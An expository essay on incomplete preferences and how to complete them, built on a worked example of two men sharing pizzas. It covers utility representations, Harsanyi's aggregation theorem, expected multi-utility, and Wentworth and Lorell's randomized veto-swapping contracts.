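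When e is below 1/3, both men still prefer pepperoni to mushroom and disagree about where anchovy ranks, so the ranking fails for the same reason as without trade. Between 1/3 and 1/2, David would rather hold mushroom and John would rather hold pepperoni. They have no joint preference among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, so a utility function can give all three the same number. Between 1/2 and 2/3, both men prefer mushroom to pepperoni, but David still prefers anchovy to both, and the ranking fails again. Above 2/3, both men prefer mushroom to pepperoni and to anchovy. Pepperoni and anchovy can then share a number, with mushroom above them and sausage at the top. More chances to trade bring e closer to 1, so the ranking keeps passing for every n above 4.

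So the ranking can pass for opposite reasons. With two chances left, it passes because David and John disagree about more pairs than before, and with four left, because they disagree about fewer. We therefore can't tell whether trade has made the two men agree more just from knowing that a utility function fits.

In both cases, the ranking passes only because the list is short. If we add a pepperoni pizza with a dollar taped to the box, it fails for every value of n, because David still prefers anchovy to both pepperoni pizzas and John still prefers both to anchovy (own working). David and John can agree about mushroom because they can trade it to the vegetarians for sausage, which they both like best. They still disagree about pepperoni and anchovy, which they can't trade for anything else.

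The results also depend on how strongly each man wants the sausage. If John's number for sausage were 10 instead of 4, mushroom would be worth 2 + 8e to him, and he would prefer holding it to holding pepperoni if e were above 1/8. The answers for one, two, three and four chances would change from no, yes, no, yes to yes, no, no, yes, even though he would still rank the dinners in the same order (own working).

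### Deadlines, news and commitments

Wentworth and Lorell treat the thing being valued as a mushroom pizza at a particular time. At the start of an evening, with four chances to trade left, both men would give up an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one. For David this means trading his second-favourite dinner for his second-worst, with nearly a one in three chance that no vegetarian comes and he has to eat it. As chances pass without an offer, the mushroom pizza loses value to both men, though their tastes in food don't change. With one chance left, David would much rather have the anchovy back, and both would rather have pepperoni.

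News can have the same effect as a deadline. Suppose the men have four chances left and learn that vegetarians are rarer than they thought, so that each chance has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.25. Then e falls from 0.684 to 0.344, and mushroom falls to 2.03 for David and 2.69 for John. Before the news, both men preferred mushroom to pepperoni and to anchovy, but now they have no joint preference in either case (own working). If they had just traded an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, at least David would regret it, although the trade was a good one given what they knew.

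Treating each pizza at each time as a separate option makes it harder to find one utility function that covers them all. Both men prefer holding mushroom with two chances left to holding it with one chance left, and they can't rank anchovy against either. So the combined list fails the test, even though the ranking with two chances left passes on its own (own working). This doesn't matter for ordinary swaps, which compare two pizzas at the same moment, because a separate ranking for each moment is enough. If the men could pay the restaurant to stay open for another hour, they would also have to compare pizzas held at different times.

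The dependence on time affects what the two men should commit to. Suppose that at the start of the evening, with four chances left, they both prefer mushroom to pepperoni and sign a contract that fixes this ranking for good. If someone offers them mushroom for pepperoni when only one chance is left, they must trade a pizza worth 2 to David and 3 to John for one worth 1.75 and 2.5, which leaves both worse off (own working). Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the men would probably need to commit to a policy, meaning a rule for what to do at each time and in response to each piece of news. Here the rule could be to take mushroom for pepperoni with three or more chances left and refuse with one or none. With two left, the men disagree, so the policy would need some other way to decide.

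The numbers so far assume that the men agree about how likely the vegetarians are to turn up. Suppose there are four chances left, and David thinks each has a probability of 0.25 while John thinks it is 0.05. Mushroom is then worth 3.05 to David and 2.37 to John, so David would rather hold mushroom and John would rather hold pepperoni. They would both prefer mushroom if they shared David's estimate, and pepperoni if they shared John's (own working). This gap comes from their different estimates, and could arise even between two people who wanted exactly the same dinners. David and John could close it by finding out whose estimate is right.

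### When everything has a price

As the number of chances grows, e gets closer to 1 and mushroom becomes worth almost 4 to each man. John likes mushrooms more than David does, but this then hardly matters because neither expects to eat any. If they could exchange every pizza at a known rate, we might expect both men to value each one by what they could get for it.

According to the Fisher separation theorem, a version of this idea, the owners of a firm can agree on its investments even if they want to spend their money at different times. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* describes two stages. The firm first chooses whatever has the highest present value, and each owner then borrows or lends to get the money when they want it. Suppose a project costs $100 now and pays $120 in a year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10%. The $120 is worth about $109 today, so the project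 makes the owner about $9 richer. Patient and impatient owners therefore both want the firm to go ahead. A patient owner can wait for the $120, while an impatient one can borrow about $109 now, spend the $9 left after paying for the project, and repay the loan with the $120 (own working).

Econlib (2019) quotes the economist Jack Hirshleifer's statement of the theorem, which assumes perfect competition and complete markets. It then applies the idea to a complaint by the investor Kevin O'Leary about a chief executive who wants to give $100 million of a company's money to charity. O'Leary would rather the company paid out its profits so that each shareholder could choose their own charities. Shareholders can disagree about charities and still agree that the company should make as much money as it can.

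The pizzas can work in the same way. Suppose a shop next door buys and sells any pizza, or any part of one, at fixed prices: $8 for cheese, $10 for mushroom, $11 for anchovy, $12 for pepperoni and $14 for sausage. Suppose also that David and John no longer have to eat the same thing, and each can do what he likes with his half of whatever they hold. If they hold pepperoni, David can sell his half for $6, buy half an anchovy pizza for $5.50 and keep 50 cents. So he would rather hold pepperoni than anchovy, although he would rather eat anchovy. John also prefers to hold pepperoni, since he would rather eat it anyway. Both now rank the pizzas by price, so one utility function can represent the ranking (own working). The function still works if we add a pizza with a dollar taped to it, which ranks a dollar higher than the same pizza without one.

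The agreement depends on how the market works. If the shop pays 20% less for a pizza than it charges, David gets only $4.80 for his half of the pepperoni, which is no longer enough to buy half an anchovy pizza. He would now rather hold anchovy and eat it, while John would still rather hold pepperoni, so their preferences differ again (own working). A reader of Econlib's article made a similar point about a farmer who sells his whole apple crop at wholesale prices and then buys some back at retail. The reader also noted that money is a poor substitute for some things, such as the friendships a farmer misses by working every day until he is 70. The agreement also depends on the shop staying open, because after it closes, each man's pizza is worth what he gets from eating it.

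### What prices leave unsettled

Prices rank what the men hold, but they don't settle what the men should eat. That doesn't matter if each man can spend his half of the money on his own dinner, but if they still have to share one pizza, even the ranking by price can fail. Suppose they agree to sell whatever they hold and buy the most expensive pizza they can afford. With $12 they would eat pepperoni, and with $11 they would eat anchovy, so David would rather have less money (own working). The separation theorem works for shareholders because the firm can pay out its profits and each shareholder can spend their share separately, which David and John can't do if they must share a dinner.

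Risk causes another kind of disagreement. Suppose someone offers the men a ticket that pays $14 if tonight stays dry and nothing if it rains. David and John may value it differently because they disagree about the weather or because one is more willing to gamble. But suppose they can also buy or sell, for $6, a ticket that pays $14 if it rains. Together the two tickets pay $14 whatever happens, so the dry-weather ticket must be worth $14 − $6 = $8 to both men. If someone offers it for less, either man can buy both tickets and make a sure profit, whatever he thinks about the weather. If nobody trades rain tickets, the dry-weather ticket can be worth $7 to David and $9 to John (own working).

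Companies face the same difficulty when they choose between risky plans. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) surveys fifty years of work on when all of a firm's shareholders want the same production plan. In its model, a firm pays for its inputs today, and its output tomorrow depends on which of several possible states of the world occurs. Shareholders agree about a plan's value if they could put together its payoffs from assets already on the market, a condition economists call spanning. Other plans have no market price, so each shareholder has their own valuation, and it is not clear what maximizing profit would mean.

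If the market has already closed, a change of plan can't affect what anyone buys or sells, so spanning is enough for agreement. If the market is still open, a change of plan can change prices, which affects shareholders differently. For example, if David and John own the pizza shop, a plan that makes anchovy scarce may raise the shop's profits but make David's dinners more expensive. David might vote against the plan, although John would vote for it. According to Zierhut and Hara, economists in the 1970s widely believed that shareholders would always agree to maximize market value if markets were complete. They call this a mistake because it counts the effect of prices on shareholders' wealth but overlooks the effect on what they buy. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in 1977 that spanning doesn't guarantee agreement when people trade shares. Spanning does guarantee agreement if firms also take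 prices as given, which is reasonable when each firm is too small to affect them.

Shareholders can also agree on the aim but disagree about how to achieve it. Zierhut and Hara quote a 1979 paper by the economist Oliver Hart, who argued that in a large enough economy all of a firm's original shareholders want it to have the highest possible market value. Hart added that they may still disagree about which plan would bring the higher value. He thought such disputes were less likely under spanning, because shareholders can then read the prices they need from the market instead of guessing them. David and John's disagreement about the vegetarians has the same source. Both want whichever pizza has the better prospects, but they have no market prices to show which one that is.

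In 1974, Jacques Drèze proposed replacing a missing price with the average of the owners' private valuations, weighted by how much of the firm each owns. If David and John each own half of the dry-weather ticket, its value is the average of $7 and $9, which is $8. Suppose they could swap it for $7.50 in cash. Under Drèze's rule, they should keep the ticket. David loses 25 cents on his half and John gains 75 cents on his, so John can pay David 50 cents and both are better off (own working). In the model that Zierhut and Hara use, a firm that follows this rule reaches a plan that its final shareholders can't all improve on, even if they pay each other to accept a change. The rule gives every holding a single number, so it fills all the gaps. But that number depends on what the owners currently hold and how they currently value a little more of each payoff, so it can change after every trade.

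## What a completion must respect: order of outcomes or expected utility

Drèze's rule fills every gap in David and John's joint preferences, but so would a rule that ranked anchovy last because of its smell. Which rules are acceptable depends on which shared preferences the completed ranking must preserve. A weak requirement applies only when the men know which pizza they will get. If both prefer one pizza to another, the completed ranking must too. A stronger requirement also applies to lotteries. The completed ranking must then come from a single expected-utility function and preserve every preference between lotteries that the two men share.

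### Extending the order

The weak demand can always be met. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that if strict preferences are transitive and no two options are each preferred to the other, then some ranking keeps all those preferences and ranks every pair of options, however many options there are.

Wentworth's method of putting the options in a single order always works for a finite list, and nLab's *linear extension of a partial order* gives a short proof. At least one option has nothing below it, so we can put that option at the bottom, remove it from the list and repeat.

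This procedure may never finish on an infinite list. The proof then needs the axiom of choice or a weaker principle of the same kind, and it shows that a ranking exists without showing how to find it. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a more general version that also allows indifference.

Szpilrajn's theorem provides a complete ranking, but with infinitely many options, such as the lotteries over the five pizzas, that ranking may have no utility function. Suppose the men rank lotteries by David's expected utility and use John's only to break ties. This ranking keeps every preference they share, but no utility function can represent it, for the same reason that none could represent the preferences of the diner who judged pizzas by pepperoni first and crust second (own working).

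### Why the order is not enough

The completed ranking could assign cheese 0, mushroom 1, anchovy 2, pepperoni 3.9 and sausage 4. These numbers keep every preference that David and John share about dinners, so they meet the weak demand. Now suppose the men must choose between a lottery with a 75% chance of mushroom and a 25% chance of sausage, and another with a 75% chance of pepperoni and a 25% chance of cheese. The mushroom lottery is worth 1.75 to David and 2.5 to John, while the pepperoni lottery is worth 1.5 to David and 2.25 to John. Both men prefer the mushroom lottery, but under the new numbers it is worth 1.75 and the pepperoni lottery is worth 2.925 (own working).

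The new numbers overstate how much better pepperoni is than mushroom. For both men, the step from mushroom to pepperoni is a quarter the size of the step from cheese to sausage, but the new numbers make it nearly three quarters the size.

David and John can run into this problem without gambling. If they hold a mushroom pizza and have a 25% chance of swapping it for sausage, they already hold the mushroom lottery. The pepperoni lottery could be a pepperoni order from a kitchen that sends cheese by mistake 25% of the time. An agent that used the new numbers would trade the mushroom pizza for the pepperoni order, against the wishes of both men.

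More chances to trade don't quickly fix this. With three or more chances left, both men would rather hold mushroom than pepperoni. The new numbers make mushroom worth 1 + 3e, where e is again the chance of at least one offer of sausage, and this exceeds pepperoni's 3.9 only with twelve or more chances left. With three to eleven left, an agent using these numbers would refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom, although both men want the swap (own working).

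If every future trade were certain, each option would lead to a known dinner, and a completion would only need to respect the order of the dinners. When trades are uncertain, the differences in utility between dinners matter too, so a completion that the men will use for such trades has to respect expected utility.

The spacing of the numbers can also decide whether the options have a utility function before anyone completes the ranking, as the change to John's number for sausage showed. His number for mushroom can have the same effect. If it rises from 2 to 2.9, he still ranks the five dinners in the same order, but holding mushroom with two chances left to get sausage is now worth 3.38 to him, more than pepperoni at 3. David already valued mushroom above pepperoni, so both men now prefer it. They still disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so a ranking that used to fit a utility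 function no longer does (own working).

### Harsanyi's theorem

Requiring a completion to respect expected utility leaves much less freedom than requiring it to respect only the order of outcomes. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group respects its members' unanimous preferences, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem assumes that the group and each member have complete preferences over lotteries, and that these preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

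Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four such axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both doesn't change the preference. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, mixing a small enough chance of C into A doesn't make it worse than B, and mixing a small enough chance of A into C doesn't make it better than B.

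Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the result for a finite set of outcomes. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its utility function has the form

U = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions, θ₁ to θₙ are their weights and γ is a constant that makes no difference to the preferences. Some weights could be negative at this point. If the group also finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, it can use weights that are all zero or higher.

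A completion must keep strict preferences too, so the weights can't all be zero. Under the veto rule, the pair prefers a lottery only when both men gain, so a completion could give David all the weight. If the pair also prefers a lottery when one man gains and the other is indifferent, both weights must be positive (own working).

We can derive the weighted sum for the pizzas from two cases in which both men are indifferent. Let U be the completed function, with cheese at 0 and sausage at 4.

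1. An 80% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of sausage is worth 1.6 to David and 2.4 to John. So is an 80% chance of pepperoni with a 20% chance of cheese. U must give the two lotteries the same value, which puts pepperoni exactly 1 above mushroom.
2. A one-third chance of anchovy with a two-thirds chance of mushroom is worth 5/3 to each man. So is a 5/12 chance of sausage with cheese otherwise. U must therefore give anchovy 5 minus twice its number for mushroom.
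3. Both men find mushroom at least as good as a 25% chance of sausage with cheese otherwise, and no better than a 50% chance. So U must put mushroom somewhere from 1 to 2.

If we write mushroom's number as 1 + w, with w between 0 and 1, then pepperoni's is 2 + w and anchovy's is 3 − 2w. We get these numbers by giving John's utilities a weight of w and David's a weight of 1 − w (own working). Choosing w therefore fixes every number. The table compares three values of w with the numbers that kept only the order.

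| Pizza | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 3/4 | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.9 |
| Anchovy | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Anchovy ranks above both mushroom and pepperoni when w is below 1/3, between them when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and below both when w is above 2/3. It ties with pepperoni at w = 1/3 and with mushroom at w = 2/3, so all five completions of the order are still possible (own working).

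Other menus have completions that no weights can produce. Suppose the restaurant adds an olive pizza, worth 2.2 to David and 1.5 to John. David prefers anchovy to olive and olive to pepperoni, and John has the opposite preferences, so a completion of the order could rank olive above both other toppings. But a coin toss between pepperoni and anchovy is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, so both men prefer the toss to olive. An expected-utility function that ranks olive above both other toppings can't agree with them, because it gives the toss the average of the two toppings' utilities, which is lower than olive's (own working).

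### Objections to the conditions

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the general theorem with two people, Ann and Bob, who each receive a piece of fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. One coin toss gives both people the fruit they like or gives both a coconut. Another decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances under either toss, so the unanimity condition makes the two tosses equally good for the group. If we count two coconuts as zero, the value of both people getting their fruit is therefore the sum of the values of each getting it alone.

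Someone who cares about equality could object that the first toss is better because Ann and Bob get the same outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers who accept the unanimity condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for uncertain prospects. Other critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, reject independence. A group might think that tossing a coin between mushroom and anchovy is fairer than choosing either one. But if the group is indifferent between the two pizzas, independence doesn't allow it to prefer the toss.

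The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Danan and colleagues point out that Harsanyi's result becomes an impossibility when members' beliefs differ. Unanimous preferences can then rest on opposite predictions. Suppose David thinks there is an 80% chance that a vegetarian will come tonight and John thinks there is a 20% chance. Someone offers them a bet that gives them anchovy if a vegetarian comes and mushroom if not. The bet is worth 2.6 to David and 1.8 to John, while a coin toss between the two pizzas is worth 2 and 1.5. Both prefer the bet because each expects to get the topping he likes better. An agent that averaged their estimates and put the chance at 50% would be indifferent between the bet and the toss, whatever weights it used (own working). David and John therefore have to deal with their disagreement about whether a vegetarian will come before they can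 complete their preferences by weighting their utilities.

### A gap among lotteries

The men's preferences over cheese, mushroom, anchovy and sausage passed the test for a single utility function when pepperoni was unavailable, but they fail it once we include lotteries. A 90% chance of mushroom with a 10% chance of sausage is worth 1.3 to David and 2.2 to John, so both prefer it to plain mushroom. David still prefers anchovy to both the lottery and plain mushroom, while John ranks anchovy below both. David would prefer anchovy to the lottery until the chance of sausage reached two thirds (own working).

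Any two lotteries that an agent can't rank create the same problem if its preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. Suppose the agent can't rank p against q but prefers sausage to p. Let p+ be p with a small chance of sausage mixed in. By independence, the agent prefers p+ to p. It can't find q at least as good as p+, because transitivity would then make q at least as good as p. If p+ were at least as good as q however small the chance of sausage, continuity would make p at least as good as q. So for a small enough chance, the agent prefers p+ to p but can't rank q against either, which is strong incompleteness (own working).

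So among lotteries, the preferences that Wentworth and Lorell call weakly incomplete in *Why Not Subagents?* contain no true gaps. Preferences that pass the test on a short list of options can therefore fail it when the list grows. This holds even if nobody can add a dollar to a pizza, because adding a small chance of sausage has the same effect.

### Expected utility without completeness

We can leave gaps in the preferences and still use expected utility. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann asked what remains of the theory without the completeness axiom, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of its axioms. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote his view that the axiom is hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. They give the example of a patient who, even with clear figures, may have no clear preference between a treatment that should add 20 years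 of life at 70% quality and one that should add 15 years at 90% quality.

Suppose an agent's "at least as good as" ranking of lotteries is transitive, ranks every lottery at least as good as itself, and satisfies independence and continuity. Then there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds p at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. Conversely, any ranking produced by such a set satisfies these conditions. Danan and colleagues credit this result to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004). Economists call this way of representing preferences an expected multi-utility representation, and the agent's preferences are complete exactly when one function is enough.

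David's and John's utilities form such a set. Its functions must have the right spacing between the utilities of different outcomes, while functions that represent only the order need not. The earlier set, which gave each pizza its own function with a value of 1 for every pizza at least as good and 0 for the rest, represents the men's joint preferences about dinners. But its function for pepperoni gives the mushroom lottery 0.25 and the pepperoni lottery 0.75, so the set does not represent David's and John's shared preference for the mushroom lottery (own working).

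We can add any weighted average of David's and John's utility functions to the set without changing the pair's preferences, because any change that raises both functions also raises their average. Every expected-utility completion in the table is such an average, so completing the preferences this way means choosing one function that was already implicitly in the set and using it alone.

Danan and colleagues show that a group can have complete preferences even when every member's preferences have gaps. If the group respects unanimity and some technical conditions hold, its utility function is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. So the group has to choose how to fill each member's gaps as well as how much weight to give each member.

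Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows geometrically what completeness adds. Under independence, a preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them. In the pizza example, we can plot each swap as a point, with David's gain on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical. Both men favour the swaps in the top right quarter. An expected-utility completion widens this quarter to half the plane, bounded by a straight line through the origin, and w sets the line's slope.

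Swapping mushroom for anchovy raises David's utility by 2 and lowers John's by 1. Swapping anchovy for pepperoni lowers David's utility by 1 and raises John's by 2. Together the swaps raise each man's utility by 1, so a completed ranking that ruled out both would rule out a change that both men want. It must allow at least one, and it allows both when w is between 1/3 and 2/3. The veto rule blocks both (own working).

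Karni and Vierø measure how incomplete someone's preferences are by finding the range of sure payments that the person can't rank against a given lottery. A similar measure for David and John uses chances of sausage, with cheese otherwise, instead of payments. David finds anchovy as good as a 75% chance of sausage and John finds it as good as a 25% chance, so the pair can't rank anchovy against any chance between 25% and 75%. The range is 25% to 50% for mushroom and 50% to 75% for pepperoni (own working).

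This gives a quick check on a proposed completion, which must choose one chance from each range. The order-only numbers put pepperoni at 97.5%, well outside its range. Staying inside the ranges isn't enough, because the three choices must also correspond to the same w. If we give mushroom 1, anchovy 2 and pepperoni 3, each is within its range, but the pepperoni lottery still has a higher expected utility than the mushroom lottery, 2.25 to 1.75 (own working).

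Truman Bewley's theory, first circulated in 1986, attributes gaps in an agent's preferences to its beliefs instead of its tastes. The agent has one utility function but considers several probabilities reasonable, and prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected utility under all of them. Suppose John dines alone, with four chances left to swap mushroom for sausage, and thinks the probability of each could be anything from 5% to 25%. Holding mushroom is then worth between 2.37 and 3.37 to him, so he can't rank it against pepperoni, which is worth 3 (own working). Bewley adds that such an agent keeps what it has unless an alternative is better under every probability it considers.

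### Is independence reasonable for an agent with gaps?

The results above depend on independence, which some economists think is harder to defend without completeness. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, imagines someone who sees fifteen draws with replacement from an urn of black and white balls. Nine of the draws are black. The person may be willing to make a small bet on black but have no settled preference about a bet with stakes 100,000 times as large. This can happen even if each extra dollar matters equally to them, because they may want stronger evidence before risking so much. For such a person, the small bet is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of the large one, so independence requires them to treat the two bets alike.

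Hill avoids this by applying independence only where the person already has a preference in both of the comparisons it links. The person may then be undecided about the large bet, but can't prefer the small bet to no bet while preferring no bet to the large one. He weakens transitivity in a similar way, because a chain of small increases in the stakes could otherwise lead the person from accepting the small bet to accepting the large one.

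In *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017) also doubt independence but defend transitivity for an individual. They argue that the usual case for independence assumes an agent can rank every complicated lottery built from its options, which an agent with incomplete preferences can't do. Incompleteness makes transitivity easier to accept, because an agent that need not rank difficult pairs is less likely to be forced into two rankings that together imply a third it rejects.

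Hill's example is about doubtful beliefs, but David and John know how much they like each pizza. If they also know the chances of each trade, the example gives them no reason to abandon independence, and the weighted sums still apply. If they doubt their estimates of how often vegetarians turn up, they may reasonably want better evidence before they risk a good dinner.

### Choosing one completion

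The simplest method is to fix the weights, but the men's preferences alone don't determine what w should be. If David and John add their numbers as they stand, they use w = 1/2, and anchovy ranks between mushroom and pepperoni. If John had written his utilities on a scale from 0 to 12 instead of 0 to 4, adding the two columns would amount to using w = 3/4, and anchovy would rank below both (own working). As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, we can build any weights into the scales and call the result a plain sum.

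The choice may be easier for one person who is torn between several utility functions. In *Completing incomplete preferences*, Qiu (2016) gives the example of someone who is sometimes in the mood for wine and sometimes for beer, and must choose between a wine tasting and a beer festival a month from now. Qiu scales the utility function for each mood so that the same two outcomes get 0 and 1, then weights each mood by how relevant she thinks it is. He argues that comparing utilities across one person's moods makes more sense than comparing them across people, though the result still depends on which two outcomes set the scales.

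In 2015, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proposed another method, in which a cautious agent values each lottery by the utility function that gives it the lowest certainty equivalent. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is as good as the lottery. If David and John use chances of sausage in place of sure amounts, they value each pizza by whichever man likes it less. Cheese is then worth 0, mushroom and anchovy 1 each, pepperoni 2 and sausage 4. This ranking covers every pair of lotteries and places one above another whenever both men prefer it (own working).

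But cautious ranking violates independence. A coin toss between mushroom and anchovy is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John, so its cautious value is 1.5, although each pizza has a cautious value of only 1. This can leave both men worse off when they trade. Suppose they can have either the toss or a 30% chance of sausage with cheese otherwise, which is worth 1.2 to each of them. They choose the toss. After the coin lands, someone offers them the 30% chance of sausage in exchange for the pizza they got. That chance ranks above either pizza, so they swap however the coin lands, and they end up with an option both like less than the toss. The veto rule would have avoided this loss, because David would refuse to give up anchovy and John mushroom (own working).

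A cautious agent can apply caution to each swap instead of to each option. If it judges each swap by its worst-case gain, it will swap only when every utility function shows a gain, which is the veto rule again. Qiu uses caution about swaps to explain why people often ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it: they worry that it is worth little when buying and a lot when selling. His model is less extreme than the worst-case rule, since it takes a weighted average over all the utility functions after a transformation that counts bad cases more heavily.

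In an experiment, Qiu also let people split their chances between 20 euros in a month and a smaller or equal payment immediately. When the immediate payment was 15 euros or less, the median participant put the whole chance on the later payment. The median chance on the later payment fell to 65% at 18 euros, 45% at 19 euros and zero at 20 euros. Someone with a single expected-utility function would put everything on one payment unless exactly indifferent (own working), so the split choices are hard to explain with one such function. But they don't prove that the participants had gaps in their preferences. Qiu cites other researchers who explain similar choices by a wish to avoid responsibility or by uncertainty about future preferences.

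Hill describes two ways to complete preferences when the gaps come from doubtful beliefs. One is to use only the beliefs held with enough confidence given what is at stake, as a government does when it bases its climate policy only on scientific certainties. The other is to use every belief, however uncertain, as an entrepreneur does when following a gut feeling. Both methods produce a decision, but they may produce different ones from the same evidence.

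The men could also toss a coin to decide whose ranking to follow all evening. This is fair in one sense, but it can be worse for both than a compromise. Suppose the restaurant will offer either anchovy and pepperoni or mushroom and anchovy, with equal probability. The table shows what they would choose from each menu and each man's expected utility (own working).

| Ranking they follow | Anchovy or pepperoni? | Mushroom or anchovy? | Worth to David | Worth to John |
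|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's | anchovy | anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| John's | pepperoni | mushroom | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| David's or John's, by coin toss | depends on the toss | depends on the toss | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| David's on the first menu, John's on the second | anchovy | mushroom | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weighted sum with w = 1/2 | pepperoni | anchovy | 2.5 | 2 |

Both men do better with the weighted sum than with the coin toss. The toss sometimes gives David anchovy where the weighted sum would give pepperoni, and sometimes gives John mushroom where the weighted sum would give anchovy. In each case one man gains 1 and the other loses 2. Both men also do better with the weighted sum than with David's ranking on one menu and John's on the other, although each ranking is a good completion by itself. To avoid such losses, the men must use the same weights on both menus, so they must agree on the weights before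 they know which menu they will get.

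## Completing preferences by agreement and chance

To use a weighted sum, David and John have to agree on how much each man's utilities count. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a contract that doesn't need such weights. Before the first offer arrives, each man promises to give up one of his vetoes, and a random draw determines which promises take effect. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of a committee can always gain from a contract like this as long as their joint preferences are strongly incomplete, and conclude that such preferences won't last.

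### Swapping vetoes

Under the veto rule, John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and the two swaps together would turn a mushroom pizza into a pepperoni pizza. So John agrees to stop blocking the swap to anchovy if David agrees to stop blocking the swap to pepperoni. Together they then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, which leaves no two toppings unranked.

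To see what this is worth to the men, suppose they start with cheese and get three offers. Each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings they aren't holding, and they trade myopically. The table gives the chance of each dinner and each man's expected utility, all in 64ths (own working).

| Who gives up his veto | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | Worth to David | Worth to John |
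|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 207 | 207 |
| John only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 214 | 202 |
| David only | 4 | 19 | 4 | 37 | 202 | 217 |
| Both | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 208 | 214 |
| John always, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 210 | 210 |

In the first row, the men accept the first offer, because they prefer anything to cheese. They are equally likely to get each of the other four toppings, so each has a chance of 1/4. If they hold mushroom, they accept two of the four possible offers, pepperoni and sausage, so the chance that they get mushroom first and still have it after two more offers is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/64. If they hold anchovy, they accept only sausage, so the chance that they get anchovy first and keep it is 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64. The sausage column never changes, because nobody vetoes sausage and every offer has the same chance of being sausage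 until they have it.

If both men give up their vetoes, both gain, but David's gain is tiny. He loses 3/64 of mushroom and 2/64 of anchovy and gets 5/64 of pepperoni. If anchovy is worth a to him instead of 3, his gain in 64ths is 5 × 2 − 3 × 1 − 2a = 7 − 2a, so he would sign only if anchovy were worth less than 3.5 (own working). Wentworth and Lorell expected this difficulty. If the men have many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy, David gives up more than he gets.

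### What the random draw adds

John and David solve this by making their promises depend on chance. As soon as they sign the contract, one random draw determines whether John gives up his veto for the whole evening, and another determines whether David does. They choose the two probabilities so that they are as likely to end up with anchovy as they were without the contract.

Suitable probabilities exist because John's concession makes anchovy more likely and David's makes it less likely. If both concede for certain, the chance of anchovy falls from 9/64 to 7/64, so David is conceding too often. We therefore keep John's concession certain and lower David's probability of conceding. The chance of anchovy is 13/64 when David's probability is zero and falls without jumps to 7/64 as his probability rises to one, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal 9/64 somewhere in between. If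 anchovy had become more likely when both conceded for certain, David's concession would be certain and John's would depend on the draw.

For three offers, David's probability is 2/3, because 13 − 6 × 2/3 = 9. Compared with the veto rule, this only moves a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each man's expected utility from 207/64 to 210/64. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain whatever their exact utilities, as long as their rankings stay the same. David no longer needs to ask whether anchovy is worth more than 3.5 to him (own working).

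The right probability depends on the offers. If only two are coming, both men can concede for certain and the chance of anchovy doesn't change. With four offers, David should concede with probability 0.52, and this figure falls towards 1/3 as the number of offers grows (own working). So the men can write this contract without knowing how strongly either of them feels about anchovy, but they need a good forecast of the evening's offers.

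John and David also need a way to enforce the contract. The table is a prisoner's dilemma, because each man does better by keeping his veto whatever the other does, although both would do better if both gave theirs up. If David keeps his veto, John gets 207 by keeping his own and 202 by giving it up. If David gives up his veto, John gets 217 by keeping his own and 214 by giving it up. The draw adds another problem, because in one case out of three David keeps his veto while John has to give up his. John's prospects are then worth 202/64, less than he had without a contract, so he would like to cancel it (own working). A single agent torn between two standards would need a precommitment or a change to its own preferences instead of a contract, and that too would have to hold after the draw.

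### From one trio to a general claim

Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any finite list of options. Whenever the agent prefers B to A but doesn't rank C against either, it can add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. It can choose these probabilities so that C stays as likely as before, while B becomes more likely and A less likely, which every member of the committee wants.

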